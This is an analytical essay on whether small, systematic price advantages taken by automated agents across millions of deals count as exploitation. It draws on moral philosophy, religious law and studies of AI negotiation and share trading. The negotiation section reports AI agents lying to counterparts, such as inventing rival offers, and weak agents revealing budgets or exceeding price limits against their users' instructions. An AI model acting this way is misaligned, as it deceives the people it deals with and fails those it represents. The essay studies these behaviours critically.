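# Small unfair gains across millions of automated deals: when do they amount to serious exploitation?

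## What is a slightly unfair deal, and what could be added up?

Moral philosophers use "exploitation" to mean taking unfair advantage of another person. Their standard examples involve someone who loses a great deal, such as a stranded traveller who pays a fortune for water or a labourer who works for years at very low pay. Software that buys and sells for companies can instead take slightly more than a fair share from each of millions of people, so that every deal looks nearly fair while the total runs into millions of dollars. Moralists and courts dealt with versions of this problem long before such software existed, and they disagreed about whether many trivial unfairnesses amount to a serious one.

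### An example with figures

Suppose a resale company uses a program to buy second-hand goods from private individuals. In one year the program makes 5 million purchases, five from each of 1 million sellers, at about $20 apiece. Each seller would accept as little as $16 for the item, and the company would pay as much as $24. The $8 difference is the deal's surplus, the value that the two sides create by trading, and the price determines how they divide it. At $20 each side gains $4, and we assume that this equal split is fair.

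The program pays $19.60. It can do so because it estimates the lowest price a seller will accept far better than any seller can guess the highest price the company would pay. The company now gains $4.40 and the seller $3.60. The excess is the 40 cents the company gains beyond its fair share. It equals 2% of the fair price, or a tenth of what the seller should have gained.

Over the year, each seller misses out on $2 and the company collects an extra $2 million. These figures are hypothetical, but measurements from real automated markets can show how realistic they are.

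In a variant, the losses all fall on one person. Someone who buys, sells and books nearly everything online deals with systems like this one 2,000 times a year, or five to six times a day, and loses 40 cents each time. By the end of the year, they have $800 less than they would have had if the deals had been fair.

The counterpart is the person on the other side of a deal from the automated system, and the principal is the person or firm for whom the system bargains. If anyone exploits the sellers, it is presumably the principal. Malmqvist and Szigeti's *Exploitation and Joint Action* (2019) considers people who strike an exploitative deal for somebody else's benefit. It treats a go-between who is a mere stand-in, for instance because he only carries out orders, as a means by which the person who benefits does the exploiting. A program that applies its owner's pricing rule fits that description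 well. An AI agent with a lot of freedom to choose its own tactics fits it less well, but the company still put the agent to work and keeps the money.

### How a deal can exploit someone who gains from it

The sellers in the example may still be exploited even though they all agree to the price and are better off for having sold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from mutually beneficial exploitation, where both sides gain but the terms are unfair. In its example, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She gains because she values her life at more than $1,000, but the seller still takes unfair advantage of her.

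She is better off than with no deal but worse off than with a fair one, because the seller has taken part of the surplus that should have gone to her. The 40 cents in the running example is a loss only compared with a fair deal, since a seller who had kept the item would have been $3.60 worse off.

Malmqvist and Szigeti describe a more ordinary case. A woman who has just arrived in a new country needs money for food and rent and has few prospects of work. An elderly man offers her domestic work and tells her that the pay will be very modest and the work hard. She accepts because nothing better is available. He has not threatened or deceived her, and he did not cause her poverty. But he could have offered more, and he offers the terms that suit him best because he knows she can hardly refuse. Malmqvist and Szigeti think there is a good case for calling this exploitation.

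Theories differ on what a fair share is. Some divide the surplus equally, while others use the price in a competitive market free of pressure and hidden information. The philosopher Richard Arneson, cited in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remarked that there will be as many conceptions of exploitation as there are theories of fair treatment. The running example assumes that an equal split is fair in order to study only the effect of scale.

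### Four patterns

A large unfair gain can arise in several ways, three of which involve the same 40 cents. The table uses the equal split throughout.

| Pattern | Example | Loss per deal | Loss per victim | Gain per taker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large taking from one person | A buyer underpays one seller by $800 in a single sale | $800 | $800 | $800 |
| Many takers, one victim | 2,000 different buyers each underpay the same person once | $0.40 | $800 | $0.40 |
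| One taker, one victim, repeatedly | One buyer underpays the same person 2,000 times | $0.40 | $800 | $800 |
| One taker, many victims | One buyer underpays a million people five times each | $0.40 | $2 | $2 million |

The desert hiker case involves one large unfair gain. It also shows why the equal split can only be an assumption. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, the bottle creates a surplus of about $1 million and the seller gets 0.1% of it, so an equal-split theory would imply that she is exploiting the seller. This problem doesn't arise with second-hand goods at $20, where neither side is desperate.

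Employment is a familiar example of repeated takings from one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a worker who produces $10 of value an hour, would work for $2, and receives $3. The surplus is $8 an hour, as in the running example, and the employer keeps $7 of it. On an equal split the worker should get $6, so the excess is $3 an hour. That sounds small, but it comes to $6,000 over a working year of 2,000 hours, and few people would ignore that total when judging the employer.

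When there are many takers and one victim, she still loses $800, but nobody has taken more than 40 cents. She therefore has trouble finding someone to hold responsible for the whole loss.

Catholic moral theology classified small thefts in a similar way. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Theft* (1912), stealing something of little value is usually a venial (slight) sin, but small thefts at different times can "coalesce" into a mortal (grave) one, whether the thief steals from one owner or from many. When several people join forces against one victim and the loss is notable, each of them is gravely guilty, even if their contribution was small. Theft differs greatly from the running example because the owner never agrees to it. The article lets small thefts coalesce because the damage is serious. This reasoning is easy to follow when one owner bears all the damage, but when there are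 many owners, it is unclear who suffers the serious damage.

The same article measures a grave sum in two ways. The relative measure depends on the victim's means, so stealing a day's wages from an ordinary artisan is grave, and so is stealing a trifling amount from a beggar. The absolute measure is a sum that is grave to steal even from the richest person or corporation, because otherwise people would lose the incentive to work and the confidence they need in dealing with one another. The article sets this sum at ten to fifteen dollars for the United States of 1912. By the relative measure, taking $2 a year from a seller of average means would hardly count. If the $2 million matters, the absolute measure seems to explain why better, since it concerns the thief's effect on society at large.

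The pattern of one taker and many victims is the hard case because in each of the other patterns someone loses $800 and can object to it, while none of the million sellers loses more than $2 a year. Adding up one person's losses may be called accumulation, and people do it whenever they read a bank statement. The $2 million total comes from adding up different people's losses. Philosophers call this aggregation, and it is much more controversial because nobody bears the total.

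The $2 million is also the company's gain, however, and gain helps distinguish exploitation from other wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses it to contrast exploitation with discrimination and abuse: an employer who refuses to hire someone because of her race wrongs her, but it would be odd to say that he exploits her, since he gets nothing out of it. In a deal between two people, the excess that one side gains is the same money that the other side loses, so a theory built on two-person cases doesn't need to settle whether the gain or the loss makes exploitation serious. With a million sellers the question matters, because the company collects the whole gain while each seller loses so little that hardly any would notice.

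### Whether it is wrong, and how wrong it is

Arguments about small takings often shift between two questions, whether each deal is wrong at all and how serious the whole practice is.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* (2019) that an act is either wrong or not, but that some wrong acts are more serious than others, as murder is worse than breaking a promise to have lunch. He compares this with height. A person is either over six feet tall or not, but one person can be over by an inch and another by ten. Some Stoics held that all moral mistakes are equal. Hurka replies that a more serious wrong calls for more guilt and deserves more blame.

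Underpaying one seller by 40 cents may not be wrong, since the company had no duty to buy from anybody. According to the non-worseness claim, a deal that benefits both sides, has their consent and harms no outsider cannot be worse than no deal, provided that the stronger party was free to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most theorists of exploitation are sceptical of this claim. Even if it is true, it doesn't necessarily excuse the exploiter, because it could instead mean that refusing to deal is worse than people think.

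Consent gives a second ground. *Exploitation's grounding problem*, a recent paper in economics and philosophy, accepts that an unfair division counts against a deal but argues that morally valid consent overrides this, so a deal is wrongfully exploitative only if the consent is invalid in some way. On that view, the 40 cents could never make a purchase wrong by itself. There would also have to be a fault in how the sellers came to agree, and the program's better information about prices may or may not count as one.

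Valdman (2009) instead argues in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* that the deepest wrong is extracting excessive benefits from people who cannot, or cannot reasonably, refuse. It is doubtful that the running example meets either part of this test, because forty cents may not be excessive and a person with a $20 item to sell can often decline. The migrant worker's case meets the test far more clearly.

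Exploitation may also depend on what the gainer knows. Benjamin Ferguson, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out, points out that on the best accounts of fairness nearly every transaction is somewhat unfair, usually without either party knowing in whose favour. He concludes that a gain is exploitative only if the gainer believed, or ought to have believed, that it wronged the other person. A private buyer who pays $19.60 for an item with a fair price of $20 can't tell that the price is unfair. The resale company could find out from its own records, because its program departs from the fair price in the same direction 5 million times. So scale can affect whether a deal is wrong, as well as how much the wrongs add up to.

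A large total does not by itself make a practice seriously exploitative. At a fair price of $20, the company would still have gained $4 on each purchase, or $20 million in the year, and wronged no one. The $2 million matters morally only if something was wrong with how the company got it. But the practice is not necessarily trivial just because 40 cents is. That inference assumes that a practice can never be more serious than its parts, and the worker who misses out on $3 an hour is a reason to doubt this.

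Percentages are also a poor guide to seriousness. Hurka rejects measuring a wrong by the proportion of a duty left undone, because giving a child one sweet instead of two would then be worse than saving six lives when one should have saved ten. The absolute size of the shortfall matters instead. Similarly, it is hard to judge how serious the exploitation in the running example is without knowing what the 2% is a percentage of.

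Hurka thinks only the shortfall matters for duties to do good, so someone who saves six of the ten gets credit for the six. For duties such as the duty not to kill, he also gives some weight to the violation itself, so a killing that saved almost enough lives to be justified is still gravely wrong. His cases are far graver than a $20 sale, but the distinction could matter for small unfair gains. If the company's duty is to share the gains of trade fairly, each breach counts only as 40 cents of unfairness. If its duty is instead not to take advantage of people, each of its 5 million breaches may also carry some further weight, however slight.

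Either way, the size of the shortfall depends on what counts as the act. It is 40 cents if each purchase is a separate act, and $2 million if the company acted once, when it chose the pricing rule and switched the program on.

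## How large are the advantages that automated systems take?

The resale company in the running example gains an extra 2% of the fair price on every purchase. Researchers and regulators have measured similar advantages in an office marketplace, in bargaining experiments, on the London Stock Exchange and at an American stockbroker. These ranged from less than 0.01% of the value of a share trade to about a fifth of the price of a typical item. The share-trading advantage still added up to billions of dollars a year.

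### An office market run by agents

In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested what happens when AI agents of unequal quality trade on people's behalf. According to its *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office took part in a week-long market for their own belongings, each with $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The employees' answers became the instructions for their agents, which then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking back with them.

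The market ran in four parallel versions. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Anthropic honoured the deals from only one version, in which everyone had Opus and the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The losses described here are therefore those Haiku users would have suffered if their deals had been honoured.

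Many items sold in more than one version, so the prices that different agents got for the same item could be compared. On average, an Opus agent sold an item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so the advantage was roughly a fifth of the median or an eighth of the mean. Some gaps were much larger. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

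If the two models bargained equally well, gaps this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers. That is decent evidence of a systematic difference, although a small experiment can easily misjudge how large the difference is. Anthropic also notes that the agents chose which deals to make, so the figures may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

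The difference between a tilt and random variation matters more as the number of deals grows. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in their survey *An Economy of AI Agents* that agents' buying mistakes leave market prices undistorted if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Random errors also tend to cancel out in the taker's total gain. Suppose the resale program missed the fair price by 40 cents in a random direction each time. Over 5 million purchases, its expected net gain would be zero, and its actual gain or loss would typically be about $900 (40 cents times the square root of 5 million). A program that missed by 40 cents in the taker's favor every time would gain $2 million.

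The Haiku users got worse deals, but it is hard to say anybody exploited them. Chance decided who had which model, and the winners didn't know about their advantage, so they pass Ferguson's test of what the gainer knew or should have known. The gains also went to many different colleagues, a few dollars at a time. The $2.68 is a difference between the two models, so it doesn't show which price was closer to fair. A shop that picked the stronger agent because it would beat its customers' agents would be harder to defend.

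Some participants told their agents to be friendly and others told them to make lowball offers, but these instructions made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggression got about $6 more per item, though nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, and the remaining gap of about $1 could easily be due to chance. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

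The participants were volunteers from one company, trading cheap goods with colleagues. Both sides had agents, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive. A company bargaining with strangers for profit might gain more than this. It might also gain less, because many customers can go to another shop.

### Consumers with weak agents

An earlier set of simulations came closer to the case of a merchant facing many consumers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which another AI model had estimated, and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. In the baseline deals, both agents used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers tested. The researchers then gave one side a weaker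 model.

Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than the baseline, and sellers with a weaker agent received 6.9% to 14.1% less. These percentages compare prices, although the paper describes the sellers' figure as lost profit. A seller's costs don't fall with the price, so profit falls by a larger percentage. If the goods cost the seller 80% of the usual price, a 10% price cut halves the profit.

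The buyers' loss is close to the 2% in the running example. Zhu, Sun and colleagues comment that this loss may seem small but could, at scale, become a systematic disadvantage for ordinary consumers who use small models on their own devices to bargain with big merchants whose large models run in the cloud.

I would be cautious about that 2%.

The comparison covered 39 negotiations with an average price of about $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties must account for most of the result. No real customers took part, and the weak models were old or very small even by 2025 standards.

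In the simulations, most of the weaker buyers' agents sometimes paid more than the list price when their budgets were large. Often the seller's agent asked about the budget early, the buyer's agent disclosed it despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary, and the seller then raised its offers towards that figure. Even when they didn't disclose their budgets, agents with generous ones tended to settle as soon as a price was affordable. Discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the tightest and most generous budget settings.

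A price that rises with what the buyer can pay looks more like taking advantage of someone than a price that reflects better haggling in general. But the victims here were the buyers with the most money, and they could have refused. The danger for poorer users was instead that the weakest models often agreed to prices above the user's limit, in almost 12% of cases for one small model, but only when the budget was below the retail price.

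### Agents against people

Business students did worse than an AI agent when they bargained over price alone. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students at the end of an MBA negotiation course bargained by text message with GPT-5 over the sale of a property. Neither side knew the other's limit, and they had up to six rounds to agree. In the 68 sessions of the main analysis, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. In the running example, that share of the $8 surplus would be $4.82, which makes the excess 82 cents, about twice what the resale company takes.

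In this exercise, GPT-5 was always the buyer and the students were always the sellers. No pairs of students played it against each other, so the scenario itself may have favoured buyers. In a second exercise, a job negotiation over several issues, the students and GPT-5 swapped roles from session to session. The students took 53.8% of the surplus, a lead small enough to be due to chance. They had also just been coached on this type of negotiation, so the coaching, the change in roles or the kind of bargaining could explain the different result.

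Whether an uneven split is unfair depends partly on how the agent got its larger share. *PieArena* used AI judges to detect lies in matches between AI agents, and found that lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in those over price alone. Agents that lied more than their opponents also tended to get slightly more of the surplus, though this is only a correlation, and AI judges make mistakes. If an agent wins by inventing a rival offer, the other side's consent is based on a falsehood, so even people who think valid consent excuses an unfair price could object.

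AI agents do not always bargain harder than people. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a paper on methods for negotiation research, summarises an experiment in which language models made cautious offers that the other side usually accepted. People conceded less and were refused more often, and the two groups ended up with about the same total surplus. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), an experiment with nine models bargaining over supply contracts, notes that the measured shares of the surplus reflect the researchers' prompts and should not be read as a fixed bias of the models.

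If prompts and training can change an agent's share of a deal, a company has some control over how much its agent takes. Hadfield and Koh cite a result from bargaining theory that people often do better by delegating to someone less desperate for a deal than they are. Such a person can be hard to find, but a developer can in principle build an agent with whatever preferences suit its owner. Advantages can also arise without anyone choosing them. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which pricing algorithms, each learning on its own, settled on prices above the competitive level.

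### Speed races in share trading

Share trading has been automated for much longer, and there are measurements from a real market at full scale. Trading firms post quotes, standing offers to buy or sell a share at a stated price. When the price of a related asset moves, some of these quotes become out of date, and fast firms race to trade against them before their owners can cancel, a practice economists call latency arbitrage. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so some firm wins even if they all saw the price move at the same moment.

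Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, reconstructed these races from about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. They found an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth about £2, and nine in ten were worth no more than about £7.

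These races made up about a fifth of all trading in FTSE 100 shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about £60 million a year is at stake in the United Kingdom and about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The global figure is much less certain because it is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange, and their alternative assumptions give a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

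The odds clearly favour the winner of a race, but in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. Even a much smaller edge can be profitable. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that his firm was right 50.75% of the time and that "you can make billions that way".

The owners of the outdated quotes lose first. The six most successful firms won 82% of the races, but other traders supplied 58% of the quotes that racers took. Those who post quotes protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which passes the cost on to everyone who trades. The cost is roughly half a basis point, or 0.005% of the amount traded. Someone who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 50 pence, close to the 40 cents in the running example. Aquilina and colleagues think ordinary households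 saving for retirement needn't worry about it. It matters more for large investors, and the researchers calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

This probably isn't exploitation, despite the $5 billion. The racers deceive nobody and use public information, and the quotes they take often belong to other professionals. The saver who pays the 50 pence never knowingly deals with them. Aquilina and colleagues blame the design of the exchange, and they note that changing its rules could remove the prize while keeping automated trading. The firms also spend heavily on microwave links, undersea cables and specialised hardware to stay ahead, so some of what investors lose pays for the race itself, whereas in the running example the company gains every cent the sellers lose.

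### A broker that kept its customers' share

Robinhood, an American broker, attracted customers by charging no commission. It made most of its money from trading firms that paid to execute its customers' orders, a practice known as payment for order flow. To attract orders, these firms could either pay the broker or give its customers a slightly better price than the best public quote (price improvement).

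According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020), one trading firm told Robinhood that customers of large brokers typically got 80% of the value that trading firms passed back, and the broker got 20%. Robinhood negotiated roughly the reverse, explicitly offering to accept less price improvement for its customers in return for higher payments to itself. When one trading firm declined to keep paying the high rate in 2017, Robinhood stopped sending it orders.

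According to Robinhood's own analysis, its customers lost over $15 in price improvement, compared with its competitors, on the average order of more than 500 shares, and over $23 on the average order of more than 2,000. The SEC put the total loss at about $34.1 million between October 2016 and June 2019, after allowing for the commission of about $5 an order that other brokers charged. Robinhood had 9 million approved accounts by the end of that period, so the loss averages less than $4 an account. But customers did worse than they would have with competitors mainly on orders of more than 100 shares, and those who placed small orders may well have saved more in commission than they lost on price.

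This systematic tilt came from negotiated payment rates. It was also unfair in a way that the other cases were not, because Robinhood, as a broker, had a legal duty to seek the best reasonably available terms for the customers who lost out. The resale program, by contrast, works for the company that profits from it. The SEC (2020) announced that Robinhood would pay a $65 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

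In 2017 Robinhood introduced a program that sent each order to the trading firm that had given the best price improvement on that share over the previous 30 days. But the program could choose only among firms that had agreed to make high payments to Robinhood, and this excluded better prices. Because the problem was in the list of firms, anyone who examined only the program's individual choices would have found nothing wrong.

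### Could the losers have noticed?

Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of their deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked the bundles of goods they would have ended up with in each version of the market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus bundle and 11 their Haiku bundle.

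That is weaker evidence than it sounds. At least 20 of the 28 participants would have had to prefer Opus for a standard test to rule out chance, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference. Colleagues may also have hesitated to call a swap with a co-worker unfair. But the participants saw the results of all four versions side by side, which real customers never do. If they couldn't spot the difference, a person who sees one price from one agent is even less likely to.

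Part of the reason is that a seller who gets more than her minimum knows she gained, but can't tell whether she got half of the surplus without knowing how much the buyer would have paid. The fairness ratings may therefore have measured whether people found the price acceptable.

Most sellers also make too few deals to detect the tilt. Suppose second-hand prices scatter around the fair price by about $4 for ordinary reasons, such as the condition of the item. The average of five sales will then typically be off by about $1.80, far more than a tilt of 40 cents. A seller would need some 400 sales, and reliable information about the fair price of each, to see the tilt with any confidence. The person who makes 2,000 deals a year could in principle find it by keeping careful records.

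In share trading, even professionals lacked the data. Ordinary market records list successful orders but not failed attempts, so they do not show that a race took place. Aquilina and colleagues could measure the races only because the British regulator used its legal powers to obtain the exchange's full message records. Before that, the writer Michael Lewis claimed that the market was rigged and an industry lobbyist called widespread latency arbitrage a myth, with little comprehensive evidence to settle the matter.

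Robinhood's customers could have found the loss themselves only by placing the same order with another broker at the same moment, and the company also misled them. When about 150 customers asked how Robinhood made money, customer service staff left out payment for order flow, which they had been instructed in training documents to avoid discussing. Robinhood first compared its prices with competitors' in October 2018, the same month its website began to claim that its execution quality matched or beat that of other major brokers. According to the SEC, an internal analysis had found by March 2019 that Robinhood's execution was worse in many respects, and senior staff knew about it. Robinhood removed the claim in June 2019, after SEC examiners had raised concerns.

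## Can an overcharge be too small to be wrong?

Some old rules of trade imply that a loss of 40 cents on a $20 sale, which hardly anyone would notice, is not a wrong. Medieval theologians, Roman lawyers and rabbis all asked how far a price may depart from the fair one, and each group tolerated small departures. They disagreed about whether these departures were innocent or merely unpunished. They were mostly thinking of single bargains, so their reasons may not apply to a program that makes 5 million purchases.

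These writers usually measured overcharges from the going market price rather than from an equal split of the surplus. To apply their rules to the resale company, suppose that $20 is also what the item normally sells for.

### Three old rules and a 40-cent shortfall

In the thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*, Aquinas argues that people buy and sell for their common advantage, so a deal should not burden one side more than the other. Selling a thing for more than its worth, or buying it for less, is therefore unjust in itself. But he requires the gainer to compensate the loser only if the loss is considerable, because the just price is a kind of estimate without mathematical precision, so "a slight addition or subtraction would not seem to destroy the equality of justice".

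Aquinas gives no figure for "slight", though 2% would surely qualify. His tolerance for slight overcharges doesn't cover deceit, which he calls altogether sinful when someone uses it to get more than the just price. It therefore wouldn't excuse a program that invented a rival offer to gain its 40 cents.

Roman law was far more lenient. Cendejas Bueno explains in *Justice and Just Price in Francisco de Vitoria's Commentary on Summa Theologica* that it let buyers and sellers bargain freely, but a seller who had received less than half the just price could make the buyer pay the difference or dissolve the sale. The rule seems to have begun with land. Medieval jurists extended it to all goods, and to buyers who had paid more than double the just price.

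Under the Roman rule, the seller of a $20 item would have a claim only if the company had paid less than $10. None of the sellers in the running example would accept less than $16, so the company could take the entire surplus in every deal and still pay well above that.

Jewish law has the most detailed rule. Leviticus 25:14 forbids both buyers and sellers from taking unfair advantage over a price, which Jewish law calls *ona'ah*. According to Warhaftig's *Consumer Protection*, the rabbis of the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law, divided cases by how far the price was from the market price. If it differs by less than a sixth, the sale stands and nobody owes a refund. If it differs by exactly a sixth, the sale stands, but whoever gained must return the whole difference. If it differs by more than a sixth, the victim can cancel the sale.

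A sixth of $20 is $3.33. The company's 40-cent shortfall is about an eighth of that, so the sale would stand and the company would owe nothing. If it had paid only $16, the shortfall would have been a fifth of the price, and the seller could have cancelled. In Anthropic's office market, the gaps between strong and weak agents ranged from an eighth to a fifth of a typical price, so some would fall below the one-sixth limit and others above it.

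The rule does not fit the running example perfectly. It covered trade between Jews, and it partly exempted private people who sold their own belongings, the kind of people the resale company buys from. These sellers could charge more than the market price, since buyers know that people ask extra for things they are attached to. Authorities disagreed about whether such a seller has a claim when she is the one who gets too little. The Bach, a seventeenth-century commentary, suggests that she may well have knowingly sold for less.

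The rabbis also argued over the size of the tolerance. *Algorithmic Pricing*, the Online Handbook for Jewish AI Ethics' collection of Jewish sources on automated price-setting, reprints a story about Rabbi Tarfon, who told the merchants of Lod that the limit on overcharging was a third. They rejoiced, but he then added that customers could return goods all day, instead of only for as long as it takes to show them to a merchant or a relative. The merchants asked for the old rule back. Apparently they preferred a smaller margin to giving customers more time to check prices.

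### May a merchant overcharge on purpose?

The rule that an overcharger need not repay anything below a sixth doesn't settle whether he may overcharge deliberately. Nachmanides (Ramban), a thirteenth-century Catalan rabbi, argues in his commentary that anyone who intentionally overcharges breaks the biblical commandment (in English in hebrewbible.app's *Kommentar zu Wajikra 25:14*). The rule about a sixth, he says, concerns only refunds and cancellations, and exists because people don't usually go back on a purchase over so little.

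He points out that the rabbis exempted land sales from refunds, even though the biblical passage that forbids overcharging is about selling land. He concludes that an overcharge can be forbidden even when no refund is owed.

The *Sefer ha-Chinuch*, an anonymous thirteenth-century guide to the commandments, permits charging up to a sixth above the market price, which Nachmanides forbids. Warhaftig quotes a practical reason from it, that this keeps the necessities of life available, presumably because merchants would not bring goods to market without some room for profit. Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Metzia 50a-b* (2016) attributes a different reason to the same book, that everyone forgives such a small amount, so the seller has done nothing wrong.

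Asher ben Jehiel, a leading authority of the next generation known as the Rosh, could not decide whether a small overcharge is forbidden. Levy's *Laws of Ona'a* reports how a later code, the Arukh ha-Shulchan, explains his doubt. The overcharge may break the commandment even though the sale remains valid, or it may be standard commercial practice, to which the commandment doesn't apply. The Rosh advises a God-fearing person to satisfy both opinions, which in practice means charging the market price. The Shulchan Aruch, the most widely accepted code of Jewish law, quotes both opinions without choosing.

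Shneur Zalman of Liadi, the founder of the Chabad movement, gives one of the stricter answers in *The Rules Governing Unfair Gain and Deception*, part of his code. He forbids an excess of even one perutah, a coin of very little value, and says that a trader must point out the other side's mistake. He admits that a small deviation could simply be part of the price, since buyers sometimes pay extra for a thing they particularly want and sellers sometimes mark goods down because they need cash. He still tells God-fearing people not to risk breaking a biblical prohibition.

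The resale company breaks a commandment 5 million times a year without ever owing anyone a refund if Nachmanides is right, and does nothing wrong if the *Sefer ha-Chinuch* is right. Which of them has the better case depends on why anyone should tolerate small overcharges. The reason could be that the fair price is imprecise, that people are presumed to waive small sums, or that trivial wrongs cost too much to pursue in court.

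### When nobody knows the exact fair price

Aquinas relies on the just price being imprecise, an idea later theologians developed. According to Cendejas Bueno, they treated the just price as a range, from low (*pretium pium*) through moderate to high (*pretium rigidum*). Any price within the range was lawful. The Jesuit Juan de Lugo wrote that only God knows the exact just price.

If the fair price of an item might be anything from $19 to $21, nobody can show that $19.60 was too little. But honest errors tend to cancel out over many deals, so a long record of prices makes it possible to check whether they consistently favored one side.

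Suppose honest pricing errors have a standard deviation of $1, so a typical price misses the fair one by about a dollar, and suppose each error is independent of the others. The average error over a number of deals then has a standard error, or typical distance from zero, of $1 divided by the square root of that number. Over 10,000 deals the standard error is 1 cent, so an average shortfall of 40 cents is 40 standard errors from zero, which chance would practically never produce.

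This result depends partly on the errors being independent. If the program misjudges a whole brand or season in the same way, its errors are correlated and averaging removes less of them. With a correlation of only 0.01 between any two errors, the standard error never falls below about 10 cents, however many deals there are. The shortfall would still be four standard errors from zero, so a company could attribute it to error only if the errors were strongly correlated.

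Averaging ten thousand deals gives the gap between price and benchmark to within a cent or so, but it doesn't correct an error in the benchmark. The calculation compares what the company paid with $20, which is somebody's estimate of the fair price. If that estimate is 40 cents too high for every item, the company paid the fair price all along, and the average will show a shortfall that doesn't exist.

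This is a defence for a company that has adopted a mistaken benchmark in good faith, but it may not last once the company learns of the mistake. Aquinas holds that a trader who unknowingly sells defective goods commits no sin but must compensate the buyer when he finds out, and it would be natural to treat a faulty price estimate similarly.

The defence is much weaker if the company's own program values an item at $20 and then offers $19.60. An honest valuation could be wrong, but it is as likely to be too low as too high, so the company still expects to come out 40 cents ahead. The prices the company pays other people for the same goods are also evidence of their value. Levy discusses shops that quote everyone a high price and give a discount to those who ask. He treats the discounted price as the actual one, so on his view the shop overcharges the customers who don't ask.

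There may be no exact fair price, only a range. A buyer who always paid near the bottom of that range would then never pay an unfair price. Francisco de Vitoria, the sixteenth-century theologian whose views Cendejas Bueno describes, considered traders who made their living within such a range. They bought goods from people who were carrying them to the city and resold them there, unchanged, at a higher price. Vitoria wanted these traders expelled from the republic because they made goods more expensive for the people who needed them. But he did not require them to repay their customers, since he assumed that each price had stayed within the just range.

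For Vitoria, then, a business could be objectionable even though its individual prices were not. He objected that these traders added nothing of value, which is hard to say of a company that finds buyers for used goods. His argument therefore gives only limited support to the idea that a planned series of low but defensible prices is unfair.

Even small overcharges are not tolerated where people can settle an amount exactly. Shneur Zalman requires a trader to return even one perutah if the error is in the weight, measure or count. Aquinas regards knowingly using a faulty measure as fraud. Warhaftig and Levy both report that where the authorities have fixed a price, as they did for bread and bus tickets in Israel, charging even a penny too much breaks the rule.

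A rule about worn coins from Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and jurist, comes close to distinguishing a stray error from a constant one. *Mishneh Torah, Theft 7:12* (Sefaria) lets people spend a coin that has lost less than a sixth of its value, because most people let such a loss go, but forbids them to use it as a weight. A plausible reason is that spending a light coin costs one person a little once, while weighing with it makes every later sale wrong in the same direction.

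A pricing rule with a built-in shortfall also works in one direction. The important difference from short weight is that the seller sees the $19.60 and can turn it down, while a customer who gets short weight doesn't know what she is accepting.

### Do sellers forgive small sums?

A presumption that people waive small losses doesn't depend on uncertainty about the price. If sellers don't mind losing 40 cents, they would waive the loss even if someone could measure it to the cent. Nachmanides says that the thresholds reflect people's opinions, which makes the presumption a factual claim about what people are willing to let go.

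People who let a small overcharge go may be forgiving only mistakes. Shneur Zalman describes the custom as overlooking errors in judging what a thing is worth, because nobody can judge it exactly. A woman who shrugs off a shopkeeper's apparent mistake could reasonably change her mind when she learns that he planned it and does the same to everyone.

Jewish law also limits waivers. Warhaftig cites the Talmudic sage Rav, who held that a general agreement not to complain about the price is ineffective because the buyer "does not know what he is waiving". Maimonides wanted the seller to state the difference between the price and the true worth. By that standard, if an automated buyer's website terms had sellers waive all complaints about price, the waiver would have no effect.

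In a Talmudic passage on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, the rabbis ask whether a buyer waives a shortfall of less than a sixth at once, or only after she has had time to show the goods to a merchant or a relative. If she waives it only after that time, the waiver presupposes that she could have discovered the shortfall. The sellers in the running example could show the item to a friend, but they can't see that the program underpays everyone.

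The presumption also doesn't hold for someone who traded through an agent. According to Warhaftig, she can cancel the deal even if the price was off by less than a sixth, because she never waived anything and the agent exceeded his instructions by accepting a poor price. People whose AI agents accept slightly bad prices might make a similar complaint, although it is doubtful that software counts as an agent under Jewish law.

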